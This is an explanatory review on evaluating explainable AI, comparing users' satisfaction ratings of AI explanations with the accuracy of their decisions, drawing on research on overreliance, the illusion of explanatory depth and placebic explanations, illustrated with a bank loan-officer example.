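# User ratings of AI explanations compared with the accuracy of users' decisions

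## What explanations are for and how their success is measured

Explainable AI (XAI) is the set of methods and interfaces that give people reasons for an AI system's output. A credit model might flag an application as risky and list the debts and missed payments that counted most against it. A chatbot might write a paragraph justifying its answer. Researchers judge these explanations by asking users whether they were clear, complete or helpful, or by testing what users can do with them, such as predict the system's next output or reach a correct decision. The results of the two approaches often differ, and people can rate an explanation highly yet decide no better than they would without it. This matters to designers because ratings are much easier to collect than scored decisions.

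Suppose a loan officer has to approve or reject an application. The bank's AI recommends rejection and lists its reasons: high existing debt, a short credit history, and two late payments. The officer can follow the recommendation or override it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that explanations become useful when nobody can write down in advance everything a system should do. In one of their examples, a bank may want a fair lending model but have no definition of fairness complete enough to program, so a person has to look at the model's reasons to notice discrimination that nobody anticipated. They point to postcode sorting and online ad servers as systems that don't need explanations, because their errors have minor consequences or because long use has shown that they work.

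People also want explanations for different purposes. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) distinguish six: improving a model, assessing what it can do, supporting decisions, adapting how one controls it, learning about a subject, and auditing. They asked 35 XAI experts and 32 crowd workers with investment experience to rate how much twelve qualities of an explanation matter for each purpose (the crowd workers skipped model improvement). For auditing, the two groups together gave the highest rating to faithfulness, meaning that the explanation truthfully reflects how the AI reaches its recommendations (4.66 out of 5). For decision support, they gave it to whether the explanation conveys how certain the AI is (4.31). These ratings are opinions about what users need, which Liao and colleagues separate from outcomes such as better decisions.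 Still, they fit the situation of the loan officer, who has to work out when the AI is likely to be wrong.

### The measures

Five measures recur in this research. The table defines each one for the loan case.

| Measure | What researchers record | What the bank learns |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation satisfaction | How good, complete or useful officers say the explanation is, usually on an agreement scale | Whether officers like the explanation |
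| Rated understanding | How well officers say they understand the model | Whether officers feel that they understand it |
| Tested understanding | Officers' scores on questions that require the understanding they claim | Whether they do understand it |
| Decision accuracy | The share of officers' final decisions, made with the AI's help, that are correct | Whether the bank gets good decisions |
| Overreliance | How often officers accept the AI's advice when it is wrong | Whether officers catch the AI's mistakes |

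A common test of understanding is forward simulation, in which people see a new case with its explanation and predict what the AI will output. Doshi-Velez and Kim specify that the correct answer is the model's output, even if that output is wrong. If the model wrongly recommends rejecting a reliable borrower, a loan officer who predicts the rejection is marked correct. In a related test, counterfactual simulation, she says what would have to change in the application for the model to approve it.

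Decision accuracy, unlike forward simulation, is scored against what was true about the borrower, so researchers need cases with known outcomes, such as old loans that customers did or did not repay. An officer could score perfectly on forward simulation by predicting every recommendation and still decide badly because she follows even the wrong ones. She could also decide well from long experience while understanding almost nothing about the model.

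Accuracy is also an incomplete measure. An officer who accepts every recommendation from a model that is right nine times in ten will be right nine times in ten without exercising any judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on this problem and defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. The rates of these two errors don't show whether the advice changed the decision, since an officer may already have reached the same view as the AI. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments had people decide first, then see the advice and revise their decision if they wished. Researchers can then count how often people who started wrong switched to the AI's correct answer, and how often people who started right kept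 their answer when the AI was wrong.

Raees and Papangelis distinguish trust, an attitude that researchers mostly measure by questionnaire, from reliance, which is observable behaviour. An officer may distrust the model but have to use it anyway, or she may trust it highly because it tends to agree with her.

### The chain from explanation to decision

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues give the most explicit reasoning for why satisfaction ratings might be related to users' decisions in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), a report written for the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. They propose that good explanations that satisfy users enable them to build a good mental model, meaning their own understanding of the AI system, which in turn enables appropriate trust and good performance. For example, a bank's loan officer who finds the system's reasons clear and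 satisfying would come to understand how it weighs debt against income, learn which recommendations to doubt, and make fewer bad loans.

Hoffman and colleagues introduce the chain with the words "By hypothesis", and the hypotheses they say researchers should test include that satisfying explanations improve performance. If every link held firmly, a questionnaire at the start of the chain could replace scored decisions at the end, but each link can fail separately.

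Hoffman and colleagues distinguish explanation goodness, which independent researchers judge in advance using a checklist of features such as clarity and precision, from satisfaction, which users report after working with the system. An explanation can meet the researchers' criteria and still leave users dissatisfied, because what counts as an explanation depends on what the user already knows and wants to do.

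The step from satisfaction to understanding is weaker. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a later journal article that carries over much of the 2018 report, cautions that people may feel satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. It also concedes that the chain is "deficient" as a psychological model. Explanations can even reinforce a mistaken understanding, for instance by overwhelming people with detail or leaving them no way to ask questions. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system, so their questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, partly collects users' ratings of their own understanding, which may differ from what a test would show.

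Hoffman and colleagues warn that the link from understanding to performance is "not to be taken for granted", and they cite older experiments in support. Berry and Broadbent found that people could run a simulated industrial process well while their understanding of it was limited or even incorrect. St-Cyr and Burns found that people who drew more adequate diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour better, so two tests of understanding may disagree. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test.

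Whether trust depends on performance is unsettled. In the 2018 version, a good mental model leads to both appropriate trust and good performance. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review from the same research programme, instead describes appropriate trust as a result of better mental models and better performance. If so, an officer's trust would result from having decided well with the system, and a high trust score would be poor evidence that good decisions will follow. Confidence can also rise without accuracy, as in one of the three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where showing people the AI's prediction improved their accuracy and adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

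### Three levels of evaluation

Besides choosing what to measure, researchers have to choose who does the task and how close the task is to real work. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the options into three levels.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task or a shortened version of it. The bank would have its own loan officers assess applications with the explanations on screen and check whether they made better decisions or caught more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also propose a demanding comparison with how much a human colleague's written reasons would have helped. This level gives the most direct evidence but costs the most because experts' time is scarce.

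Human-grounded evaluation keeps human participants but simplifies the task. Members of the public might predict the model's output for an invented applicant with three attributes, or pick the better of two explanations. Researchers can recruit many people cheaply and control how complex the task is.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants. Researchers compute a score as a proxy for explanation quality, such as how few factors the explanation mentions or how closely it matches the model's behaviour. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this approach most suitable when experiments with people have already shown that the type of model is understandable. The number of factors is easy to count, but an explanation that mentions few may omit one the user needs.

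The level of an evaluation and what it measures are separate choices, though easily confused. A bank could study its own officers at their desks and collect only satisfaction ratings, while a laboratory could score members of the public on hundreds of decisions. Asking people to pick the better of two explanations counts as human-grounded evaluation, but it measures only their preference.

Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which simplified tasks and which computed scores predict results in real applications. This still matters because researchers mostly work outside real applications. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, reported that results on a proxy task, a simplified task used in place of the decision itself,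 did not predict results on the decision. Not every study needs to score decisions, however. Shymanski et al. (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, test only satisfaction and comprehension, on the ground that joint human-AI performance is not a goal of the explanations they study. Joint performance is a goal when the explanations are for a loan officer.

### A worked example with two designs

In an example with invented numbers, a bank's AI gives advice on 100 yes-or-no applications and is right on 80 of them. The bank tries two explanation designs with its officers. Because the only answers are yes and no, an officer who rejects the AI's advice decides correctly if the advice was wrong and incorrectly otherwise.

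| | Design A | Design B | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating by officers (out of 5) | 4.2 | 3.5 | none |
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 76 (95%) | 73.6 (92%) | 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 17 (85%) | 10 (50%) | 20 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 79 | 83.6 | 80 |

Officers prefer design A by a clear margin, and with it they do slightly worse than the AI would have done with no officer involved. Design B costs them a little more good advice and saves them from many more errors. (The fractions are averages over many officers.)

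The general formula is short. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *a* the share of right advice that people accept, and *w* the share of wrong advice that they accept, which is the overreliance rate. Then

decision accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*).

An officer's accuracy is the AI's own accuracy of 80, minus one point for each piece of correct advice she rejects, plus one point for each piece of wrong advice she catches. This comes to 80 − 4 + 3 = 79 for design A and 80 − 6.4 + 10 = 83.6 for design B.

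How often people follow the AI therefore doesn't determine how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time. Their accuracy can then be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they override. In the bank, officers using design A override seven of every 100 recommendations, so they could have made anywhere from 73 to 87 correct decisions.

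Which design leads to more correct decisions also depends on the AI's accuracy. If acceptance rates stay fixed while the model improves, officers using design B outperform the AI alone only while it is right in fewer than about 86 cases in 100. Above about 92, design A leads to more correct decisions than design B. At 95, officers would get 91 right with A and 89.9 with B, so the bank would do better to let the model decide. These thresholds are only illustrative, because real acceptance rates would probably shift as officers noticed the improvement. The formula also counts every error equally, but a bank that loses more on a bad loan than on a missed good one would want to weight them differently.

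The officers' results with the AI can be compared with those of the AI alone or of officers working without it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses both baselines and a benchmark for the best result attainable by combining the person's information with the AI's. If the bank's officers would have made 85 correct decisions without the AI, then even design B made their decisions less accurate.

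In practice, too, doing better when advice is wrong can mean doing worse when it is right. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that misleading advice cut non-experts' correct answers on an art task from a baseline of 51.2% to 34.0%. Participants who did better on the misleading trials tended to do worse on trials where the AI was right (a correlation of −0.42). Some of them may have been rejecting more advice of every kind, but a researcher who reported only overreliance would have counted them as the better users.

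Experiments still do not routinely report both overreliance and underreliance. The review by Raees and Papangelis included only experiments that used objective measures of appropriate reliance, yet of its 22 experiments, 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance, while 16 reported accuracy.

Ratings are relevant to whether officers will use the system at all, which the table leaves out. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that how easily people can be persuaded to adopt a system may be the most powerful and direct test of it, though they allow that many users may be satisfied with shallow explanations. If half the officers dislike design B enough to switch it off, and get 70 out of 100 decisions right on their own, the bank's average falls to 76.8, which is lower than it would have been with design A.

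## Psychology experiments on the feeling of understanding

Psychologists studied how well people judge their own understanding long before researchers asked users to rate AI explanations. Their work is relevant to those ratings because satisfaction questionnaires partly measure how well users feel they understand a system. If people misjudge how well they understand zippers and bicycles, a loan officer may also misjudge how well they understand a credit model.

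In the best-known experiments, published as *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University reported that people rate their understanding of everyday devices lower after trying to explain how the devices work. They attributed the higher first rating to an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning that people believe they understand how something works in more detail than they can explain.

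### Rating, explaining and rating again

Participants went through six steps:

1. They learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a can opener and a zipper.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items and rated their understanding again.
4. They answered a diagnostic question that required them to understand the mechanism. For a zipper, such a question could be why a worn slider leaves the teeth open behind it.
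5. They read an expert's account of the mechanism.
6. They rated their understanding once more.

Participants received no new information about the device between the first rating and the one after writing. They had only tried to put what they knew into words, so Rozenblit and Keil took a lower rating after writing as a sign that people had noticed gaps in their knowledge.

The drop in ratings was moderate. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) reports that Johnson and colleagues calculated a Cohen's *d* of 0.49 from two of the 2002 studies. This means the average rating fell by about half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 69% of the first ratings were above the later average, compared with 50% if nothing had changed.

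Rozenblit and Keil ran the same test on other kinds of knowledge: facts such as national capitals, stories such as film plots, and procedures such as cooking pasta. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, the illusion was absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and stories. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, found that second and fourth graders also showed the illusion for devices but not for procedures.

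This comparison suggests that people judge some kinds of their own knowledge more accurately than others. A loan officer may be fairly accurate when she says she knows how to open an application and override a recommendation, because these are procedures. The illusion is largest for mechanisms, so she is more likely to overestimate how well she understands the way the model weighs debt against income. Researchers have since applied the same experimental method to AI explanations.

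*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) describes two other experiments that directly tested people's knowledge of objects they had seen or handled many times. In Lawson's study, most people made mistakes when they had to draw a bicycle or recognise where its pedals, chain and frame belong, and many experts made the same mistakes. Nickerson and Adams showed people fifteen drawings of a US penny, only one of which was correct, and fewer than half picked the right one.

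### Why people overrate their grasp of mechanisms

Rozenblit and Keil proposed four causes. One is that people mistake what they can see for what they remember. Someone looking at a bicycle can work out how the chain drives the wheel, and may think she knows this from memory. In support, Rozenblit and Keil found that people initially rated their understanding higher for devices with more visible parts relative to hidden ones.

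Zemla and Corral point out a problem with this evidence. Devices whose parts are mostly visible also tend to have fewer parts, so they may be easier to understand. They therefore kept the device constant. In their first experiment, 329 undergraduates rated their understanding of 41 devices from pictures. Half the students saw each object whole, and half saw it with its parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 among students who saw whole objects and 4.22 among those who saw the parts. The difference appeared for 40 of the 41 devices.

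So seeing the parts lowered people's ratings, whereas the correlation across devices suggests it would raise them. Relative to the spread of the ratings, this effect was at least as large as the drop in the 2002 data after people gave explanations. But the students did not have to explain any of the devices, so the experiment doesn't show which group judged its understanding more accurately.

Another proposed cause is that people mistake knowing the names of parts, or roughly what the parts do, for knowing how the mechanism works. *Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) describes this as confusing insight into what a system's larger units do with insight into the smaller parts that make them work. A driver knows that the brakes stop the car, and perhaps that they have discs and pads, without knowing how pressure on the pedal reaches the wheels. Similarly, a loan officer may know that a credit model has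 a "risk score" without knowing how the model computes it.

Zemla and Corral's findings fit this account. In a second experiment, they removed the pictures and gave students true-or-false questions about either mechanisms or functions. Students who had answered questions about mechanisms then rated their understanding of devices lower. Alter and colleagues earlier found a smaller illusion when they asked people how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work, rather than how the pen works. People asked how a pen works may be rating whether they can use one.

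Confusing what something does with how it works cannot fully explain the illusion of explanatory depth, because Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for natural phenomena such as earthquakes and tides, which have no function. The illusion was somewhat smaller for these phenomena than for devices, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the confusion was only a small factor.

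Explanations also have no clear end point, so people can't easily tell how much of one they are missing. An account of how a toilet flushes can stop at the handle, the valve, or the physics of the siphon. By contrast, a person asked for the capital of France either names it or doesn't, and someone retelling a film knows when she has reached the end.

The remaining cause is lack of practice at explaining. People rarely write out how a lock works, so they rarely discover that they can't, whereas they often retell stories and follow recipes and find out when they have forgotten a step.

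Practice can't fully explain the illusion, though, since education does not remove it. Gaviria and Corredor cite work by Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. Gaviria and Corredor suggest that people's ratings may partly reflect what they think they should know. In the pair's earlier experiments, the illusion was larger for social and historical topics on which people considered knowledge more desirable.

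Their 2024 experiment did not confirm this. They asked 255 students about events in their country's history and gave some of them a demanding memory task at the same time, to limit careful thought. Neither the desirability of the knowledge nor the memory task had a direct effect on the illusion. In exploratory analyses, the illusion was larger among students who did worse on the memory tasks and smaller among those who scored higher on analytical thinking.

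### General overconfidence or a changed scale

The falling ratings have two rival explanations. People may be overconfident about everything, so that any hard task lowers their ratings. Or trying to explain may change how they use the scale, so that they require more understanding for a "5" than they did before.

General overconfidence does not explain why the drop was much smaller for facts and stories and absent for procedures, although it is real. Gaviria and Corredor list studies in which people overestimated their recall, their comprehension of texts and their financial decisions. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) reports three studies, with 607 participants in total, that either gave people a sense of power or measured how powerful they felt. Power increased general overconfidence but had only a small effect on the illusion of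 explanatory depth. This suggests that the two are partly separate, since power should have affected them similarly if they were the same thing.

A change in how people use the scale is harder to rule out. Participants in the 2002 experiments learned the scale from worked examples, which should have helped keep its meaning stable. Rozenblit and Keil also warned some participants in advance that they would be tested. The warning made the drop in ratings smaller, but it was still statistically significant, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Skeptophilia's blog post *The illusion of understanding* (2015). Part of the drop therefore probably came from participants reading the question carelessly when they gave their first ratings.

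*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports three preregistered studies (the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data) in which explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things too. For example, people who had tried to explain how a zipper works reported knowing less about how snow forms. This is the most serious challenge to the usual account, which holds that explaining a zipper exposes gaps in what a person knows about zippers and so should not change their ratings of other topics.

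These people had learned nothing about how well they understood snow. They may have sensibly concluded that they know less in general about how things work than they had assumed. They may also have raised their standard for a high rating. Either change would produce the same ratings, so ratings alone can't distinguish them. The size of the drop is therefore a poor measure of how much a person doesn't know about any particular topic. Evidence such as Lawson's bicycle drawings is a firmer indication of these gaps because it doesn't depend on a rating scale.

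### Searching the internet

Just having access to an explanation can also make people feel more knowledgeable. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reports nine experiments in which some participants looked up explanations online and then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects. Searching raised these ratings, and because the subjects were unrelated, the increase could not reflect what the searchers had just learned.

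Fisher and colleagues tested several other interpretations of the effect, according to their summary of the experiments, quoted on the blog Information Literacy (2015). The effect persisted when they controlled for time spent, the content participants read and their freedom to choose what to search. It did not come from general overconfidence or from participants misreading the question. In one experiment, people who had searched expected their brains to be more active while answering unrelated questions, which suggests that they credited the knowledge to themselves and not to the internet. The effect also appeared when the search turned up no answer, so the act of searching seems to matter more than what people find.

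Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect in four experiments. Participants who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than participants who read the same explanations without searching.

People may feel that they understand something better without seeing an explanation of it. In the four experiments of *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, people read about novel natural phenomena that were not explained to them. They rated their own understanding higher if they were told that scientists understood the phenomenon, but only when the scientists' explanation was supposedly available to them. Their ratings did not rise if the explanation was supposedly secret.

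Zemla and Corral describe a related result about skill. People who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one safely, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless".

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay on these effects, suggests that people may also believe they know whatever they could easily find out by asking an AI system. This is a plausible extension of the search experiments, but they concerned search engines, not AI. If so, a "see reasons" button could raise the loan officer's rating of her own understanding even if she never pressed it.

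### Explaining political policies

If people overrate their understanding, correcting the rating might also change their judgements. *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) tested this by asking people to explain in detail how a political policy works. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower and expressed more moderate attitudes. Neither change occurred when people instead listed their reasons for supporting or opposing the policy. Such a list can consist of values and goals, so writing one doesn't require people to work out how the policy would produce its effects.

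Later experiments mostly confirmed the drop in rated understanding but not the change in attitudes. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran two preregistered close replications of the experiment that compared explaining with listing reasons, with 306 and 405 participants, and a replication of another experiment, with 343. Participants again reported less understanding after explaining a policy, but none of the key effects on extremity or on favouring one's own political side was statistically significant. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an atlas of replication attempts, records this replication and one by Walker and colleagues (2023) as failures. Walker and colleagues found that citizens took more extreme positions when they articulated their understanding of a policy.

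Ebrahimi, Hemmatian and Purmohammad (2022) did reproduce the moderating effect. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* confirmed the drop in rated understanding with a much larger sample than earlier studies had used. Its hypothesis was that people who had just tried to explain a policy would be more open to an argument about it, but the paper concluded that the exercise can make persuasion harder.

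These results suggest that making users' ratings more accurate may not improve their decisions. A person may admit that she understands less than she thought and still hold the same opinion. Similarly, a loan officer who has learned to doubt her understanding of the credit model might keep approving the same loans, so a drop in her rated understanding would not show that her decisions had improved.

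### The sense of understanding as evidence

The philosopher of science J. D. Trout argues in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that the feeling of understanding is not evidence that an explanation is good. He notes that scientists and laypeople treat the feeling as a cue that an explanation is correct, but objects that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. A medieval astronomer could have felt that he understood the planets while believing that they orbited the earth, and a student can follow a correct derivation in quantum mechanics without feeling that they understand it.

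Trout traces the feeling of understanding partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that one could have predicted it. Both can make a false explanation feel right. In his view, the quality of an explanation depends on its accuracy, and a feeling produced by these biases is weak evidence of accuracy. In a later article, *The psychology of scientific explanation*, he describes the feeling as seductive and warns against mistaking it for genuine understanding.

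*Making sense of understanding* (de Regt, 2004) takes up Trout's challenge and rejects his conclusion that understanding is irrelevant to knowledge. De Regt defends a pragmatic account in which understanding depends on context and on scientists' skills in working with a theory that is intelligible to them. In later work he separates the feeling of understanding from understanding a theory and from understanding a phenomenon. On this account, Trout's evidence counts only against the feeling. Trout replied that de Regt had misread him, because he had distinguished genuine from counterfeit understanding and criticised only the counterfeit kind. He added that an account built on scientists' skills obscures what makes an explanation scientific.

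Trout and de Regt disagree less about the feeling of understanding than this exchange suggests. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* places them at opposite ends of a spectrum, with Trout treating understanding as objective and de Regt treating it as contextual. Yet both identify understanding with what people can do, such as answer questions and make predictions. Neither position justifies using a rating of felt understanding in place of a test.

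*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophical work that draws on Keil's experiments, argues that scientists may suffer from the illusion too. But every scientific explanation leaves something out, so if an incomplete explanation were enough for an illusion, nobody would ever understand anything. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, answers that scientists can avoid the illusion by treating their explanations as provisional and trying to prove them wrong. He recommends preregistration and formal modelling, which both require scientists to specify details that a verbal explanation can leave vague, much as Rozenblit and Keil's participants had to when they wrote out how a zipper works.

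## Experiments with empty, technical and polished explanations

People who rate an explanation respond to its wording and appearance as well as its content. Researchers can separate these effects by changing how an explanation looks or sounds while keeping its information the same, or by giving a reason that contains no information. If ratings then rise, the increase can't come from anything people learned. Psychologists were running such experiments by the 1970s, and XAI researchers have since used the same method to test whether users prefer useful explanations to empty ones.

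### Empty reasons at a copying machine

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested how closely people listen to the reasons others give them. An experimenter waited near a copying machine at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York and approached 120 adults just before they started copying. The experimenter mentioned having 5 or 20 pages and asked to go first, in one of three ways:

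1. Request only: "May I use the xerox machine?"
2. Empty reason: the same request, "because I have to make copies".
3. Real reason: the same request, "because I'm in a rush".

Anyone who wants to use a copying machine has to make copies, so the second wording gives no more information than the first. Langer and colleagues called such information placebic. A placebic explanation is phrased as a reason but gives no information.

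They reasoned that if people considered what they heard, the first two wordings should work equally well. If people instead habitually granted favours that came with a reason, the empty reason should work as well as the real one. They expected people to be more attentive when the favour inconvenienced them more. A request counted as small if the person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as large if they had fewer.

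| People who let the experimenter go first | Request only | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small request | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large request | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small requests but had no effect for large ones. The real reason seemed to help with large requests, but the difference was not statistically significant.

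The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) reworks the study's figures and finds little support for the popular claim that any reason persuades people as well as a good one. With small and large requests combined, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given the empty reason and 62.5% when given the real one. The empty reason's gain of 12.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be due to chance. The effect is clearer for small requests, where 14 people agreed instead of nine. The difference in this effect between small and large requests is also uncertain, at 33 points with a standard error of 19.

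Folkes partially replicated the 1978 study in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), also at copying machines. Two of her experiments included requests from that study, and neither reproduced its results. In another, people were less willing to help someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than someone who said they felt really sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", a much weaker claim than the popular one.

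The idea that people accept an empty reason when little is at stake, but not when more is, is still relevant to AI explanations. A loan officer might accept "rejected because the application did not meet our lending criteria" for a small loan but ask for proper reasons for a large one. However, the copier study is too small to establish this pattern even for requests to use a copier, and it recorded only whether people complied, not how satisfying they found the reason.

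### Irrelevant neuroscience

Later experiments asked people to rate explanations directly. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, tested whether irrelevant information about the brain makes an explanation seem better. They used 18 psychological findings, each with a good explanation that gave a reason for the finding and a bad one that only restated it. Participants saw each explanation with or without an irrelevant statement about the brain.

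*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reprints one of these items. People who know a fact overestimate how many others know it, a finding called the curse of knowledge. The good explanation is that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who doesn't know the fact. The bad one is that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which restates the finding. The superfluous statement is that brain scans link the curse to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge.

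Weisberg and colleagues ran the experiment with 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated good explanations higher than bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations, but not experts'. It also lowered experts' ratings of the good explanations.

Other laboratories have repeatedly found the effect with text. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but highly significant effect on laypeople's ratings. Several studies suggest that the longer text alone does not explain the effect.

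In their own online experiment, Väth and colleagues asked 430 people to rate four explanations each. Participants' expertise ranged from no high school diploma to an academic post in neuroscience. Good explanations again got higher ratings than bad ones, and irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. Unlike in the original study, Väth and colleagues found no evidence that it raised the ratings of bad explanations more than those of good ones.

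Good explanations were rated only slightly higher than bad ones, averaging 0.89 against 0.20 on a scale from −3 to +3, and some experts gave a mere restatement two or three points. Ratings also varied about as much between psychological findings as between good and bad explanations. A designer who compares ratings of two AI explanation designs on different cases could therefore mistake a difference between the cases for a difference between the designs.

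Väth and colleagues also report classroom data from 887 undergraduates, who each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge. They rated the good explanation without neuroscience highest. This pattern became clear only after about 400 students had taken part, and results varied considerably between classes. Many XAI experiments have far fewer participants in each group.

Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) extended the test to other sciences. They argue that people like explanations that refer to smaller components or more fundamental processes, even when the reference is logically irrelevant. For example, people might like an explanation of a biological finding more if it includes chemical detail. In the paper's abstract, quoted in the blog post *Language Log literally changes your brain*, they describe the preference for neuroscience as one case of this. According to Penn Almanac's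 *people prefer reductive explanations*, such details raised ratings of both good and logically flawed explanations in all the sciences they tested. In the same article, Weisberg stresses that people can still tell good explanations from bad ones and that "you get a bump for the reductive explanation".

*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists experiments in which people preferred explanations that were longer, included more causal factors, or added an uninformative label for the phenomenon. An AI explanation can easily have all three features. For example, a credit model's explanation could list twenty factors and call the result a "composite risk profile" without helping the officer see why this applicant is risky.

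The evidence that brain images make explanations more convincing is much weaker. In early experiments, people rated descriptions of research as more credible when they came with a brain image than with a bar chart. But the image also showed where in the brain the activity occurred, which the researchers' argument partly depended on, so readers may have been responding to the extra information. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) reports that attempts to replicate the effects of neuroscientific explanations and images had been largely unsuccessful by then. Michael and colleagues ran a series of replications of the image experiments with nearly 2,000 people and, after including the original data, estimated an effect close to zero.

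Scurich and Shniderman had participants read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Participants judged the same study sound when its result agreed with their prior beliefs and poor when it contradicted them. A loan officer may similarly rate an explanation highly because she agrees with the recommendation.

### Placebic explanations in AI interfaces

Eiband and colleagues (2019) applied Langer's idea to AI systems in *The impact of placebic explanations on trust in intelligent systems*. According to Shymanski et al., people using a system that recommended healthy choices reported more trust in it when a real explanation came with the recommendation, and a placebic explanation raised their trust by the same amount. If so, a higher trust rating does not show that an explanation contained anything useful.

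Shymanski et al. also review later experiments, whose results are less uniform:

- Pias and colleagues found that placebic explanations made people agree with an AI classifier much more often than no explanation did.
- Liu found that placebic explanations reduced uncertainty and increased trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had.
- Lee and colleagues found that placebic explanations made human comment moderators seem less biased, but had no such effect for AI moderators.
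- Nourani and colleagues compared meaningful and meaningless heatmaps in an image classification task, and found that users' confidence differed significantly between them.

People therefore do not accept every empty explanation from a machine. The heatmap result suggests that they may notice when an explanation makes no sense, which is easier than noticing that a sensible-sounding sentence adds nothing.

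Shymanski et al. also tested what people had learned. Participants chose the ages at which people in invented cases should start claiming US Social Security retirement benefits. Claiming later brings fewer but larger payments, so the best age depends on how long the person lives. For married couples, it also depends on both spouses' benefits. Each case listed marital status, current age, lifespan and primary insurance amount, the figure that determines a person's monthly benefit. A public online calculator supplied the correct answers.

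The researchers recruited 189 people in the United States and divided them equally into three groups. Everyone had ten practice cases and saw the best claiming ages after each answer. One group saw nothing more, while the other two also received text from an "AI agent":

- A placebic explanation restated what participants already knew, for example that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this person.
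- An actionable explanation gave a reason that participants could apply to new cases, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to increase the monthly payments.

All three groups then answered ten new cases without explanations, for a bonus that shrank with each year an answer was off. Finally, they rated their agreement with statements on a seven-point scale.

| Average error in claiming age (years) | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
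|---|---|---|---|
| Practice cases | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test cases | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

The actionable group made significantly smaller test errors than the placebic group (*p* = 0.0025). Its advantage over the group without explanations was smaller and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.073), but it earned significantly larger bonuses than both other groups. The placebic group did no better than the group without explanations, and an equivalence test indicated that their average errors differed by less than half a year.

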